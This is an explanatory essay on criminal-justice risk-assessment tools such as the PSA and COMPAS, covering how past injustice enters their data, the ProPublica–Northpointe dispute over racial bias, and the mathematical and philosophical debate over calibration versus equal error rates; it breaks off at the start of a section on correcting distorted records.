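# Risk-assessment tools in criminal sentencing and the ethics of mitigating historical injustice

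## How risk scores are made and how past injustice enters them

A risk-assessment tool is a statistical formula or program that uses facts about a defendant or prisoner to estimate how likely that person is to be rearrested or fail to appear in court. Judges in the United States consult these tools when deciding whether to hold a person before trial and what sentence to pass, and parole boards consult them when deciding whether to release a prisoner early. Developers build the tools from the records of police, courts and prisons. Those institutions have long treated some people unjustly, Black Americans above all, and their records reflect the effects of that treatment. Anyone who designs or uses a tool therefore has to decide whether to reproduce those effects, correct for them or make up for them.

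The problem is about a century old but became widely known only in 2016, when the news outlet ProPublica published an exposé and a methods paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its claim that COMPAS, a widely used tool, was biased against Black defendants is still disputed.

### How developers build a tool

Developers start from a file of past cases whose outcomes they know. They choose an outcome variable, the recorded event that the tool will predict. This is usually rearrest, which stands in for reoffending because nobody has a record of all the crimes people commit. They then look for facts in the file that tend to go with that event, keep some as inputs, and weight each by how strongly it goes with the event. For a new defendant, the tool adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a risk score, which is a number or a category. Officials treat people who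 score above a set threshold as high risk. People therefore decide both what to predict and how to use the scores. Jessica Eaglin's *Racializing Algorithms* describes much the same sequence and notes that developers and policymakers decide in advance which future behaviour is of interest.

The Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, is a fairly transparent example. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, created it in 2013 for decisions about release before trial. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the research team gathered nine datasets with 1,515,051 cases and 960 possible risk factors. It could use only the 746,525 cases in which the defendant had been free for at least part of the time before trial, since detained defendants cannot miss a hearing or be arrested again in the community. The tool is therefore based on people whom earlier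 judges chose to release. If those judges detained members of one group more readily than members of another, the data omit a different part of each group. The data cannot show how much this matters, because there is no record of what the detained defendants would have done if released.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the nine factors the researchers kept from the 960 candidates. One is the person's age at the current arrest. Two concern the present case: whether the offence is violent, and whether another charge was already pending. The other six concern the person's history: earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Different combinations of these facts are used in three forecasts: four for a missed hearing, seven for a new arrest, and five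 for a new violent arrest. The points for the first two forecasts convert to scales from 1 to 6, and the points for violence convert to a flag that is either present or absent.

The scores become recommendations only through a "release conditions matrix", a table that each locality must write to match scores to conditions such as supervision. Two counties can therefore attach different consequences to the same score, and the judge remains free to depart from the matrix. The outcome "new arrest" includes a citation or a summons as well as an arrest that ends in custody.

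COMPAS, the tool that ProPublica examined, is longer and less open. The company Northpointe first developed it in 1998, and in Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer its questionnaire when they are booked into jail. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) described a general recidivism scale that predicted a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores rank people against a comparison group of offenders, so a person with a 4 looks less risky than 60 per cent of the group and riskier than 30 per cent, and an 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of reoffending. The agency picks the comparison group, and by default the software compares women with women and men with men. The design thus already includes at least one group distinction, since a man and a woman with the same raw total can get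 different scores.

The guide also gives the form of the violence scale, but not the size of its weights. The formula combines age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of supervision, and problems with work and schooling. Both age terms have negative weights, so being younger, now or at first arrest, raises the score. In Northpointe's example, a 51-year-old man with several arrests for assault and other violence, first arrested at 33, scores 3. With the same history, he would score 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision can score high without ever having been arrested for violence. The company defends these results by arguing that a scale based almost entirely on past violence predicts poorly. It also tells staff to expect to disagree with the score in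 about one case in ten, and to override it when they do.

Northpointe reported values between about 0.65 and 0.74 for the "area under the curve", a standard measure of how well such a formula sorts people. The figure is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a person who had the predicted outcome than to a person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Scores with this accuracy are useful for describing groups but are weak evidence about any one person, and the guide itself describes risk assessment as predicting group behaviour.

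### Bail, sentencing and parole

Officials use forecasts at three points, and the justification for using them differs at each. At the bail stage, the judge must largely predict whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble in the meantime, so a tool that forecasts those events at least addresses the judge's question. But the defendant also has the strongest claim to liberty at this stage, because no court has convicted them. The Supreme Court accepted detention to prevent future crime in 1987, as a limited exception to the rule that imprisonment follows conviction. That exception has grown large. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) reports that people awaiting trial make up roughly a fifth of everyone behind bars in the country.

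At sentencing the court has established guilt, and the sentence must reflect desert, the punishment a person merits for what he or she did, as well as risk. Risk tools are less suited to this decision. The COMPAS violence scale leaves out the current offence because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict later violence in general. That may be statistically sound, but the score therefore holds no information about the seriousness of the crime before the court. The guide lists placement, supervision and case management among the decisions the tool should inform, but not the length of a sentence.

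Parole comes after sentencing, when the board decides how much of the sentence the prisoner will serve inside. Whether a risk tool is merciful at this stage depends on how the sentence was set, although it looks merciful because a good score shortens the time inside and a bad one leaves the court's sentence unchanged. By 1970 every American state had indeterminate sentencing. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) explains that under this system the legislature fixed a maximum, a prisoner became eligible for release after about a third of it, and the board chose the date. Where the maximum is decades long for a minor crime, refusing parole to a "high risk" prisoner in effect sentences them again, based on the forecast instead of the offence.

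### From parole tables to questionnaires

The first tools came out of that system. In the late 1920s the chairman of the Illinois parole board asked a group of academics, including the University of Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, to study the board's work. They found that the board spent two or three minutes on each prisoner, and that its files were so jumbled that a researcher could need up to three days to put one in order. Burgess went through the records of 3,000 paroled men and in 1928 published a table of 21 equally weighted factors. A man earned a point for each factor that placed him in a group that had broken parole less often than average. This was a real advance in consistency over the practice it was meant to improve.

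Burgess's method also openly used race and nationality as factors, along with neighbourhood and a "social type" such as hobo or ne'er-do-well. Clark Tibbitts, who had assisted Burgess, built a successor that gave prisoners white marks and black marks. Prisoners got black marks for being Black and for coming from a Black neighbourhood or going back to one. Illinois adopted Burgess's method in 1933 and remained the only state with such an instrument until the 1960s. Stevenson and Cox trace risk assessment to eugenic criminology, the theory that most crime comes from a class of people defective from birth, though other historians often place the Chicago sociologists among the opponents of eugenic thought. Stevenson and Cox reject the idea that bad origins condemn today's tools, but they worry that people can still take a label such as "high risk" as a description of someone's nature.

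Parole authorities explicitly used race to predict dangerousness between the 1930s and the 1970s, according to Harcourt's research as summarised in Marquette Law School's *Racial Disparities and Risk Assessment* (2010). By April 1974 the federal parole board was using a "salient factor score", which its researchers Hoffman and Beck described in *Parole Decision-Making* (1974). The Council of State Governments Justice Center (2013) classes that score with the second generation of assessment, which replaced unaided judgement with statistical tools based mainly on fixed facts such as age, sex and criminal history. Later tools, including COMPAS, added "needs", which are changeable circumstances that a probation officer might help with, such as drug use, housing and work.

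Today's tools leave race out, but in *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Harcourt (2015) argues that this changed less than it seems. He says that risk has been reduced to prior criminal history, which has become a proxy for race because it carries information about race without naming it. His description fits the PSA, where seven of the nine listed factors concern earlier convictions, sentences and missed court dates or a pending charge, but it fits other instruments less well. In *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, Karp (2023) found that several widely used tools also score a defendant's abstract beliefs, friends and family relationships. In *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination*, Sonja Starr (2014) reported that most states direct parole boards to consider demographic and socioeconomic factors.

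Both kinds of tool, the short checklist and the long questionnaire, were still part of American practice in 2026. Stevenson and Cox count more than 1,000 counties that use risk assessment for bail and at least 27 states that use it in sentencing. Both totals come from earlier surveys, so they are better read as rough estimates than as exact counts. Stevenson and Cox also list its use in parole, prisoner placement, probation supervision and the response to domestic violence calls. The practice extends beyond the United States, and Northpointe drew some of its methods from a recidivism scale for England and Wales. Newer software is also coming to prisons. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026) includes one on AI-powered classification tools in state corrections, but it examines a hypothetical use and does not count the prisons that have such tools.

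### How injustice gets into the numbers

Past injustice can still enter a risk score in several ways after race is taken off the form. The earliest is through the criminal law itself. Legislatures decide which conduct can produce a record, and they have steadily added new grounds for arrest. Harcourt cites figures showing that the Illinois code grew from 131 separate crimes in 1856 to 421 at the turn of this century, and the Massachusetts code from 214 to 535. If lawmakers punish one group's vices and tolerate another's, the first group will look more criminal in the records, even though the only difference is in how the law treats them.

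Police cannot enforce the criminal code everywhere at once, so arrests partly reflect their choices about what to enforce. When New York City turned to aggressive "order maintenance" in 1994, misdemeanour arrests surged immediately. A tool trained on data from the years after the change would have rated the city's population as riskier than one trained on data from the years before, even if people's behaviour had not changed. Prosecutors then choose whom to charge. The PSA counts past convictions rather than past arrests, which excludes arrests that did not lead to a conviction but makes its scores depend on the choices of prosecutors and judges.

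Those choices then become part of a person's "criminal history". One PSA factor records whether a court has ever sentenced the person to incarceration. If two people committed the same offence years ago and one judge chose jail while another chose probation, the jail sentence permanently raises the first person's risk score. COMPAS similarly uses age at first arrest, so a boy arrested because his school called the police rather than his parents carries that early arrest into his score as an adult. In many tools, arrests both shape the inputs and serve as the outcome, so checking the scores against later arrests will not reveal a bias that affects both.

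The last way past injustice enters risk scores involves no error in the records. Bad schools, closed-off jobs and unstable housing can make a person more likely to commit a crime, and a tool that detects this is detecting a real effect. COMPAS counts problems with work and schooling directly in its violence scale. The COMPAS guide for practitioners also includes "social strain" theory, which holds that crime is more common where people have no legitimate way to get what they are taught to want. Stevenson and Cox give the example of a starving person left alone with someone else's sandwich, whose risk of theft is high for reasons that have little to do with character.

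Deborah Hellman, a legal philosopher, names the two kinds of problem in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020). Accuracy-affecting injustice makes the data false. In her example of unjust policing, police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, so arrest figures overstate the link between race and crime. Non-accuracy-affecting injustice leaves the data true, but the facts they record are unjust. If a state underfunds schools in poor districts, their students may really be less prepared for work, and their school records will show this correctly. Hellman observes that most complaints about "biased data" concern the first kind. She expects it to decline as data collection improves, but better collection would not reduce the second kind.

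An example shows why the distinction is hard to apply. Imagine two groups of 1,000 released defendants. In each group 300 people commit a new crime, but police catch 200 of them in the first group and only 100 in the second. The rearrest rates are 20 and 10 per cent, so a tool that fits the records perfectly will wrongly rate the first group as twice as risky as the second. Now suppose instead that police catch half of all offenders in both groups, and that deprivation has raised the number of offenders in the first group to 400, against 200 in the second. The rearrest rates are again 20 and 10 per cent, but this time the twofold difference is real. The arrest records are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them alone which case is true, and in practice both may be partly true. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Sandra Mayson (2019) warns reformers that we generally do not know how often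 people in each group actually offend, and that without this knowledge an adjustment to the tool may not match any demonstrable reality. She adds that a judge who relies on experience instead of the tool is drawing on the same unequal past, only less precisely.

### Four things "mitigating injustice" can mean

People who agree that a score carries past injustice can still want very different responses to it. Hellman distinguishes duties to build more just institutions, duties to compensate victims, and limits on how anyone may treat a victim now. Correcting false data is a further task. Suppose a 19-year-old man comes before a bail judge. He lives in a heavily policed district, has two convictions for petty misdemeanours and one missed court date, went to a poor school, and has no job.

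One aim is to avoid adding to the injustice. The judge and the tool's designer should avoid making this man worse off because of what others did to him. They might leave his joblessness out of the score, or refuse to treat it as a reason to detain him. Hellman's principle against compounding injustice is of this kind, though she thinks other reasons can outweigh it. The principle does not require anyone to restore what he has lost.

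Correction aims to make the score match the defendant's real risk, not to favour him. Its advocates would discount the two convictions if he would not have received them for the same behaviour in a quieter part of town. Once the score is accurate, correction requires no further change, even if his real risk is high and the reasons for it are shameful.

Compensation can begin once the score needs no further correction. The official accepts that it is accurate but still gives the man some advantage, such as a higher threshold for detention, because the state or society owes him something for the school and the lost chances. Of these aims, compensation conflicts most directly with the idea that equal risk deserves equal treatment.

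The last option is to leave the score alone and change how the system responds to it. Mayson wants courts to respond to risk with support instead of restraint wherever they can. For this defendant, that could mean a ride to the courthouse and help finding work. This approach also includes larger changes, such as deciding that some risks are too slight or too badly measured to justify holding anyone.

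The same change can serve one of these aims and damage another. Leaving out unemployment keeps the tool from compounding past injustice, but it makes the scores less accurate if unemployment predicts rearrest. If a high score qualifies people for help, an official who lowers a disadvantaged group's scores to compensate for past injustice takes that help away from the people who were supposed to get it.

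## The case for accurate scores and one standard for everyone

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) opens ProPublica's charge of racial bias against COMPAS with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and had a juvenile record of misdemeanours when she and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery when he shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS rated Borden high risk, with a score of 8, and Prater low risk, with a score of 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

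Any imperfect tool will produce pairs like this, so the charge depends on how often the mistakes happen and to whom. The methods paper, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, used 7,214 defendants with two years of records and treated every score of 5 or more as "higher risk". Its counts for Black and white defendants give these shares:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
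| Of those not rearrested, rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Of those rearrested, rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Of those rated higher risk, rearrested | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Of those rated low risk, rearrested | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

ProPublica objected to the differences in false positive and false negative rates between Black and white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low-risk score.

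Northpointe replied that the right test of a score is how often its predictions come true. The share of higher-risk defendants who are rearrested, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was close to 60 per cent for both races. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race, according to CJI, the institute where Bechtel worked. At both score levels, police rearrested Black defendants somewhat more often than white ones, a small difference that runs counter to the charge that the scores were biased against Black defendants. ProPublica accepted that the higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups but insisted that the mistakes still fell mainly on Black defendants.

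COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of the Black defendants who were not rearrested as higher risk. Undark's *To Reform Criminal Justice, Design a Racist Algorithm?* describes the reporters as looking at people with a high-risk rating who were not rearrested, and then gives 45 and 24 per cent. A reader could easily take these figures for the proportion of high ratings that proved wrong. That proportion was 37 per cent for Black defendants and 41 per cent for white ones, so the misreading reverses the gap.

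The analysis had faults, but correcting them does not remove the gap in error rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The true PPVs are therefore lower than those in the table, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Critics also objected to counting "medium" scores as higher risk. If only scores of 8 to 10 count as higher risk, the false positive rates drop to 16 per cent for Black defendants and 5 per cent for white defendants, and the ratio between them grows.

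### Why both sides could be right

The two sides could reach opposite conclusions without either miscounting. In a hypothetical example, a tool gives either a high or a low score to each defendant in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, 60 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers are rearrested, so the tool is perfectly calibrated. The groups differ only in their number of high scorers, with 500 in group A and 200 in group B.

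| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 300 rearrested, 200 not | 120 rearrested, 80 not |
| Low scorers | 100 rearrested, 400 not | 160 rearrested, 640 not |
| Base rate | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33.3%) | 80 of 720 (11.1%) |
| False negative rate | 100 of 400 (25%) | 160 of 280 (57.1%) |

Among people who will not be rearrested, members of group A are three times as likely as members of group B to have a high score. Yet people with high scores are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups. This example reproduces the Broward County dispute without any bias in the tool or error in the data.

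Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule behind this pattern. For any group and any threshold,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate, and PPV the share of its high scorers who are rearrested. A share p of the group will be rearrested, and a share 1 − FNR of those people have high scores, so correct high ratings make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct high rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong high ratings as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p, the share who are not rearrested, gives the FPR. The FPR is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33.3 per cent, for group A and 0.389 × 0.667 × 0.429, or 11.1 per cent, for group B.

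If PPV is the same in two groups but their base rates differ, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. If groups A and B had equal false negative rates and a PPV of 60 per cent, the false positive rate in group A would still be about 1.7 times that in group B, because the first term of the formula is 1.7 times as large. In the Broward data Chouldechova used, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so at least one error rate had to differ at any threshold where a high rating was equally reliable for both.

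A designer can choose which equality to give up, but the choices are unattractive. Equalising false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would have raised the false negative rate for Black defendants, the share of those later rearrested whom the tool missed, to around 70 per cent. Chouldechova thought it might sometimes be better to let PPV differ, which a court could do by setting a different threshold for each group.

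She also showed how a mathematically unavoidable gap can still cause harm. Suppose a court adds 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a high score. In the example, people who would never have been rearrested serve an average of four extra months if they are in group A and one and a third if they are in group B. In Broward County, the gap persisted among defendants with few or no earlier offences and among those facing only a misdemeanour charge. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, she found that among defendants who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk score were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, down from 2.6 times before the adjustment.

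*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result that does not depend on a threshold. It sets three conditions for scores that are probabilities: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who will be rearrested have the same average score in both groups, and people who will not be rearrested also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The tool in the example meets only the calibration condition. Those not rearrested average 33 per cent in group A and 24 per cent in group B, and those rearrested average 50 and 37 per cent.

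If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who will be rearrested. Let p be the share of a group that will be rearrested, x the average score of those people, and y the average score of everyone else in the group. Suppose x and y are the same in both groups. Then p × x + (1 − p) × y = p in each group, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). If p differs between the groups, both equations can hold only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only in cases close to one of the two exceptions. The result holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risk by instinct.

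None of these researchers claimed that the mathematics settles which kind of equality matters, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. The theorems do rule out the position that a fair tool would have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. Critics of the error rates and defenders of the scores therefore both have to justify their choice between equal error rates and calibration.

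### Equal treatment for equal risk

Defenders of calibrated scores point out that nobody at a bail hearing can tell which defendants will be rearrested. A calibrated score is based on the evidence available that day, whereas a false positive rate groups people by whether they were rearrested, which is known only two years later. If two defendants each have a 60 per cent chance of rearrest on the evidence at the hearing, the judge has the same reason to detain both, and jailing one and freeing the other because of their race seems like something a court should never do.

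Uncalibrated scores would make that principle harder to follow in practice. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if a score of 7 meant a 70 per cent risk in one group and 50 per cent in another, decision-makers would have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently by group. A designer who adjusts the scores to help one group therefore gives judges a reason to consider race when interpreting them. COMPAS largely avoided this problem. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, found that among Broward defendants who scored 7, 60 per cent of white and 61 per cent of Black defendants were rearrested.

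The philosopher Robert Long makes the point from the defendant's side, in an argument that the political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out and then criticises. A Black defendant who was detained, but would not have been rearrested if released, might complain that being Black put him at greater risk of this mistake. But COMPAS does not use race, so he would have received the same score had he been white with the same record and answers. His group's higher false positive rate therefore gives him no reason to wish he had belonged to the other group. One can object that a white man in America would probably not have had the same record, schooling or address. Long's defenders can accept this, because the argument concerns the fairness of the procedure and leaves open whether society treated the man justly beforehand. The accuracy view and its rivals disagree largely about whether a court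 may separate those two questions.

Error rates also change for reasons unrelated to how anyone is treated. Suppose police in the example begin booking 400 more people from group A for trivial offences, all of them low scorers with the usual 20 per cent chance of rearrest. The group now has 920 people who will not be rearrested, of whom 200 are still high scorers, so the false positive rate falls from 33 to 22 per cent. No one's score has improved, and 400 more people have been brought into the criminal justice system, but by ProPublica's measure the tool has become fairer to group A. Sharad Goel, who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Corbett-Davies, warned in the abstract of a talk, *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups the rule is meant to protect.

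In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden isolates the same feature with a hypothetical case. Each person holds a coin that can be tossed only once, and a label on the coin gives its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads out the label. Nothing about this could be unfair to anyone. Suppose the people are then split between two rooms. In one room, half the coins are marked 90 per cent and half 10 per cent. In the other, half are marked 60 per cent and half 40 per cent. Both rooms have the same base rate of 50 per cent. If we predict heads whenever the label is above 50 per cent, the false positive rate is 10 per cent in the first room and 40 per cent in the second.

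Hedden tested eleven statistical criteria of fairness against a case of this kind. As *People are not coins* (2022) reconstructs the argument, ten of them fail and only calibration holds. A criterion that a perfectly fair prediction can violate is not a necessary condition of fairness, so the argument rules out those ten. It does not prove that calibration is necessary, let alone that a calibrated tool is fair. An unequal error rate might also be good evidence of unfairness in a real court, even though it is not unfair in itself.

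*People are not coins* replies that predictions of morally different types call for different fairness constraints. The label on a coin describes that coin, whereas a defendant's score comes from the records of other people who resembled him. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) raises a related worry, the reference class problem, and rejects the common claim that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for different groups. Among defendants given a 60 per cent risk of rearrest, the score might be right on average for both Black and white people, yet the actual rate might be 75 per cent for the young and 45 per cent for the old. These are good reasons not to treat a score as a fact about a person. But they apply equally to error rates, which also depend on how we divide people up, so they do not by themselves favour ProPublica's measure.

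### What equal error rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues made the case for a single standard mathematically. They assume that a court wants to prevent violent crime and that detention has a cost, c, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a person whose chance of committing such a crime is r has a benefit of r and a cost of c, so the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c and nobody else, whatever their race. They proved that if the rule must also produce equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, the best available rule generally has a different threshold for each group. The court would then release some people in one group while detaining people of the same or lower risk in another.

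They then estimated the price with ProPublica's data on 3,377 Broward defendants. They built their own risk model, without race, and it sorted people slightly better than COMPAS did. Every rule they compared detained 30 per cent of defendants, which was the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The comparison is with a single threshold chosen only to prevent violent crime:

| Rule | Detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by those released |
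|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for both races | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" here means that the person would have gone free under the single threshold. If a court jailed 300 of 1,000 defendants, equalizing false positive rates would jail about 42 people who would otherwise be free and release 42 riskier people in their place. On these figures, parity would harm both the people jailed to make the rates match and the victims of additional violence, though its defenders sometimes speak as if it only slightly reduced efficiency.

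The same paper reports that a single threshold also has a drawback: it would detain 40 per cent of Black defendants and 18 per cent of white ones. Among defendants who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 per cent of Black defendants and 14 per cent of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call the trade-off difficult and do not claim to settle it, though they note that a single threshold avoids sorting defendants by race, a practice American courts view with great suspicion.

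The estimates deserve moderate weight because they come from a simulation using one county's data, and no court has tested them in practice. The percentages are relative increases, so the number of additional crimes depends on how much violent crime released defendants commit. The simulation counts violent rearrests over two years, but bail detention prevents only crimes that would have happened before trial, usually a shorter period. The calculation also treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, although jailing the only carer of small children does more damage than jailing someone who lives alone. And it assumes that arrests are a fair record of violence, which is more plausible for serious crimes than for minor ones. Still, the direction of the result does not depend on these details. If the scores are accurate and the number of jail places is fixed,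 any rule other than detaining the riskiest people first will prevent less crime.

However, the number of jail places need not be fixed, and this gives supporters of accurate scores their best answer to the complaint that they leave injustice alone. If a county raised the detention threshold for everyone, it would wrongly detain fewer people of every race. It could also collect better information to make fewer mistakes, or replace jail with supervision in the community to make each mistake less harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues list all these remedies, along with social services for people awaiting trial, as compatible with a single threshold. Black defendants would gain most from a higher threshold, because more of them are in the range where the change matters.

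Defenders of accurate scores argue that historical injustice should be repaired outside the score. If bad schools and a lack of work have raised a person's risk, lowering the score does not improve the schools or create jobs. It also helps only people who have been arrested, and not neighbours who suffered the same deprivation but stayed out of court. An accurate score at least records the damage, and a government could use that record to direct money and help. Critics reply that the repair elsewhere may never come. A defendant jailed today gets nothing from a policy that the legislature might pass in ten years, and the officials who recommend waiting do not bear the effects of the delay. This objection is strong against anyone who uses distant reform as an excuse, but weaker against a county that could raise its threshold next month.

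### When accuracy means using more information

Calibration is a weak guarantee of accuracy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with a malicious designer who wants to free every white defendant. In their example, 20 per cent of defendants of each race reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30 per cent. The designer uses Black defendants' full records to sort them into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 per cent, but ignores white defendants' records and scores them all at 20 per cent. The scores are all calibrated, since people with a score of 20 per cent reoffend 20 per cent of the time whatever their race. The court applies one threshold to everyone, yet it detains the riskiest Black defendants and no white ones.

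They found no evidence that anyone had done this deliberately, but a careless designer could get a similar result by leaving out information that matters for one group. So people who defend accurate scores have to require more than calibration. A tool must also use the available evidence about as well as it can for every group, and outsiders must be able to inspect how it does so.

That demand may require the tool to use information about which group a person belongs to. Broward County offers an example involving sex rather than race. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 61 per cent of men rated high risk there were rearrested within two years, but only 48 per cent of women with the same rating. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county scored them with the same version as men, which overstated their risk.

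Purves and Davis (2023), in *Should Algorithms That Predict Recidivism Have Access to Race?*, ask whether the same reasoning extends to race. They distinguish two ways of using it. With separate cut points, the tool scores everyone the same way, but the threshold for high risk depends on race. It might be a score of 8 or higher for Black defendants and 6 or higher for white defendants, for example. With separate "tracks", the threshold is the same for everyone, but the tool weights facts about a person differently depending on race. Unstable housing might add points only for white defendants, and leaving school early only for Black defendants, if each predicts rearrest only in that group.

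Scoring Black and white defendants on separate tracks can still make a person's risk classification depend on race. In one example, a white defendant and a Black defendant have identical records, with two drug possession convictions and six points from other factors. The threshold for high risk is 10 points. Each drug conviction adds two points on the white track but only one on the Black track, because heavier policing of Black people makes a conviction weaker evidence of risk. The white defendant is therefore classified as high risk with 10 points, while the Black defendant is not, with 8.

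Purves and Davis nevertheless find a moral difference between separate cut points and separate tracks. Every white defendant would rather face the higher cut point that applies to Black defendants, and can know this before anyone looks at his file. Tracks create no such general preference, because some defendants in each group would do better on the other track and some would do worse. If tracks make predictions more accurate, the average member of each group can face a lower chance of a mistaken high rating, which makes tracks easier to justify to everyone they affect. Purves and Davis leave open whether separate cut points, which do more to equalize error rates than to improve accuracy, are wrong.

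It is uncertain how much accuracy a tool gains from using race. Purves and Davis cite work by Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp in which letting an algorithm use race kept its predictive power while narrowing the imbalance in error rates. But when Corbett-Davies and colleagues added race to their model for Broward County, it sorted defendants no better. For someone who cares about accuracy, then, whether to include race depends on how much it improves predictions in a given place.

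### Do we demand calibration anywhere else?

In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues against the idea that fairness requires calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past sexism has kept women from getting the necessary experience, so 180 of the men but only 20 of the women are qualified. A hiring committee judges each application without regard to sex. It correctly identifies 90 per cent of qualified applicants and 90 per cent of unqualified ones, among both men and women.

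The committee will approve 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified. Its approvals are right 84 per cent of the time for men and 27 per cent for women, so they are badly calibrated. Its error rates are 10 per cent for both sexes. Researchers who test for discrimination by sending out identical applications under male and female names would find nothing wrong with this committee, and most people would agree with them. To make its approvals equally reliable, the committee would have to become harder on women or easier on men. That looks like introducing bias, although by the logic of Northpointe's defence it should make the committee less biased.

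So we have to say that the hiring committee is unfair after all, that courts and employers are subject to different standards, or that calibration is not a requirement of fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen chooses the last option. He doubts that any difference between the two settings justifies different standards. The use of an algorithm cannot justify them, since a computer that reached the same verdict as the committee on every applicant would be no less fair. It also does not seem to matter that courts belong to the state, because we would judge the committee in the same way if it were hiring civil servants. He also reverses Long's argument. An unqualified man whom the committee rejected cannot complain that approval is weaker evidence of qualification for women, because an unqualified woman would have had the same 10 per cent chance of being approved.

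He suggests only that poor calibration is unfair unless it comes from a difference in base rates. He does not argue that judges should adjust scores by race, since crime prevention and political legitimacy also matter. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, adds that perhaps neither calibration nor equal error rates defines fairness. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that a failure of calibration is unfair only in some settings.

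A defender of accurate scores can reply that the committee and the risk tool produce different things. The committee gives a verdict, "qualified" or "not qualified", without saying how likely it is to be right. A risk score is useful only as an estimate of a chance, and the court restrains people because of that chance. If someone asked the committee how likely an approved woman was to be able to do the job, the truthful answer would be 27 per cent. An employer who learned this would start to discount the committee's approval of women, which is the incentive Kleinberg and colleagues describe. Lippert-Rasmussen excludes this incentive from his example by stipulating that the employer knows nothing about the difference in base rates. It would be hard to exclude from a criminal court, because researchers publish rearrest rates by race and score.

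The reply is good as far as it goes, but "one standard for everyone" can mean either that people with the same file should get the same score or that people with the same score should present the same risk. The hiring committee meets the first standard but not the second, and we are inclined to call it fair. Separate tracks for each race would violate the first to meet the second. COMPAS came close to meeting both for Black and white defendants in Broward County, which is why its defenders could treat them as the same standard. It could not meet both for men and women. Because it gave men and women with the same answers the same score, it overstated the danger that many women posed. If detention is supposed to depend on danger, the women had the stronger complaint.

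## The case for correcting distorted records

The women of Broward County could prove their complaint from the county's own rearrest figures. But if the arrest records overstated the danger from one group, a tool whose scores matched those records would pass every calibration test, and courts would still detain members of that group for a danger they did not pose.

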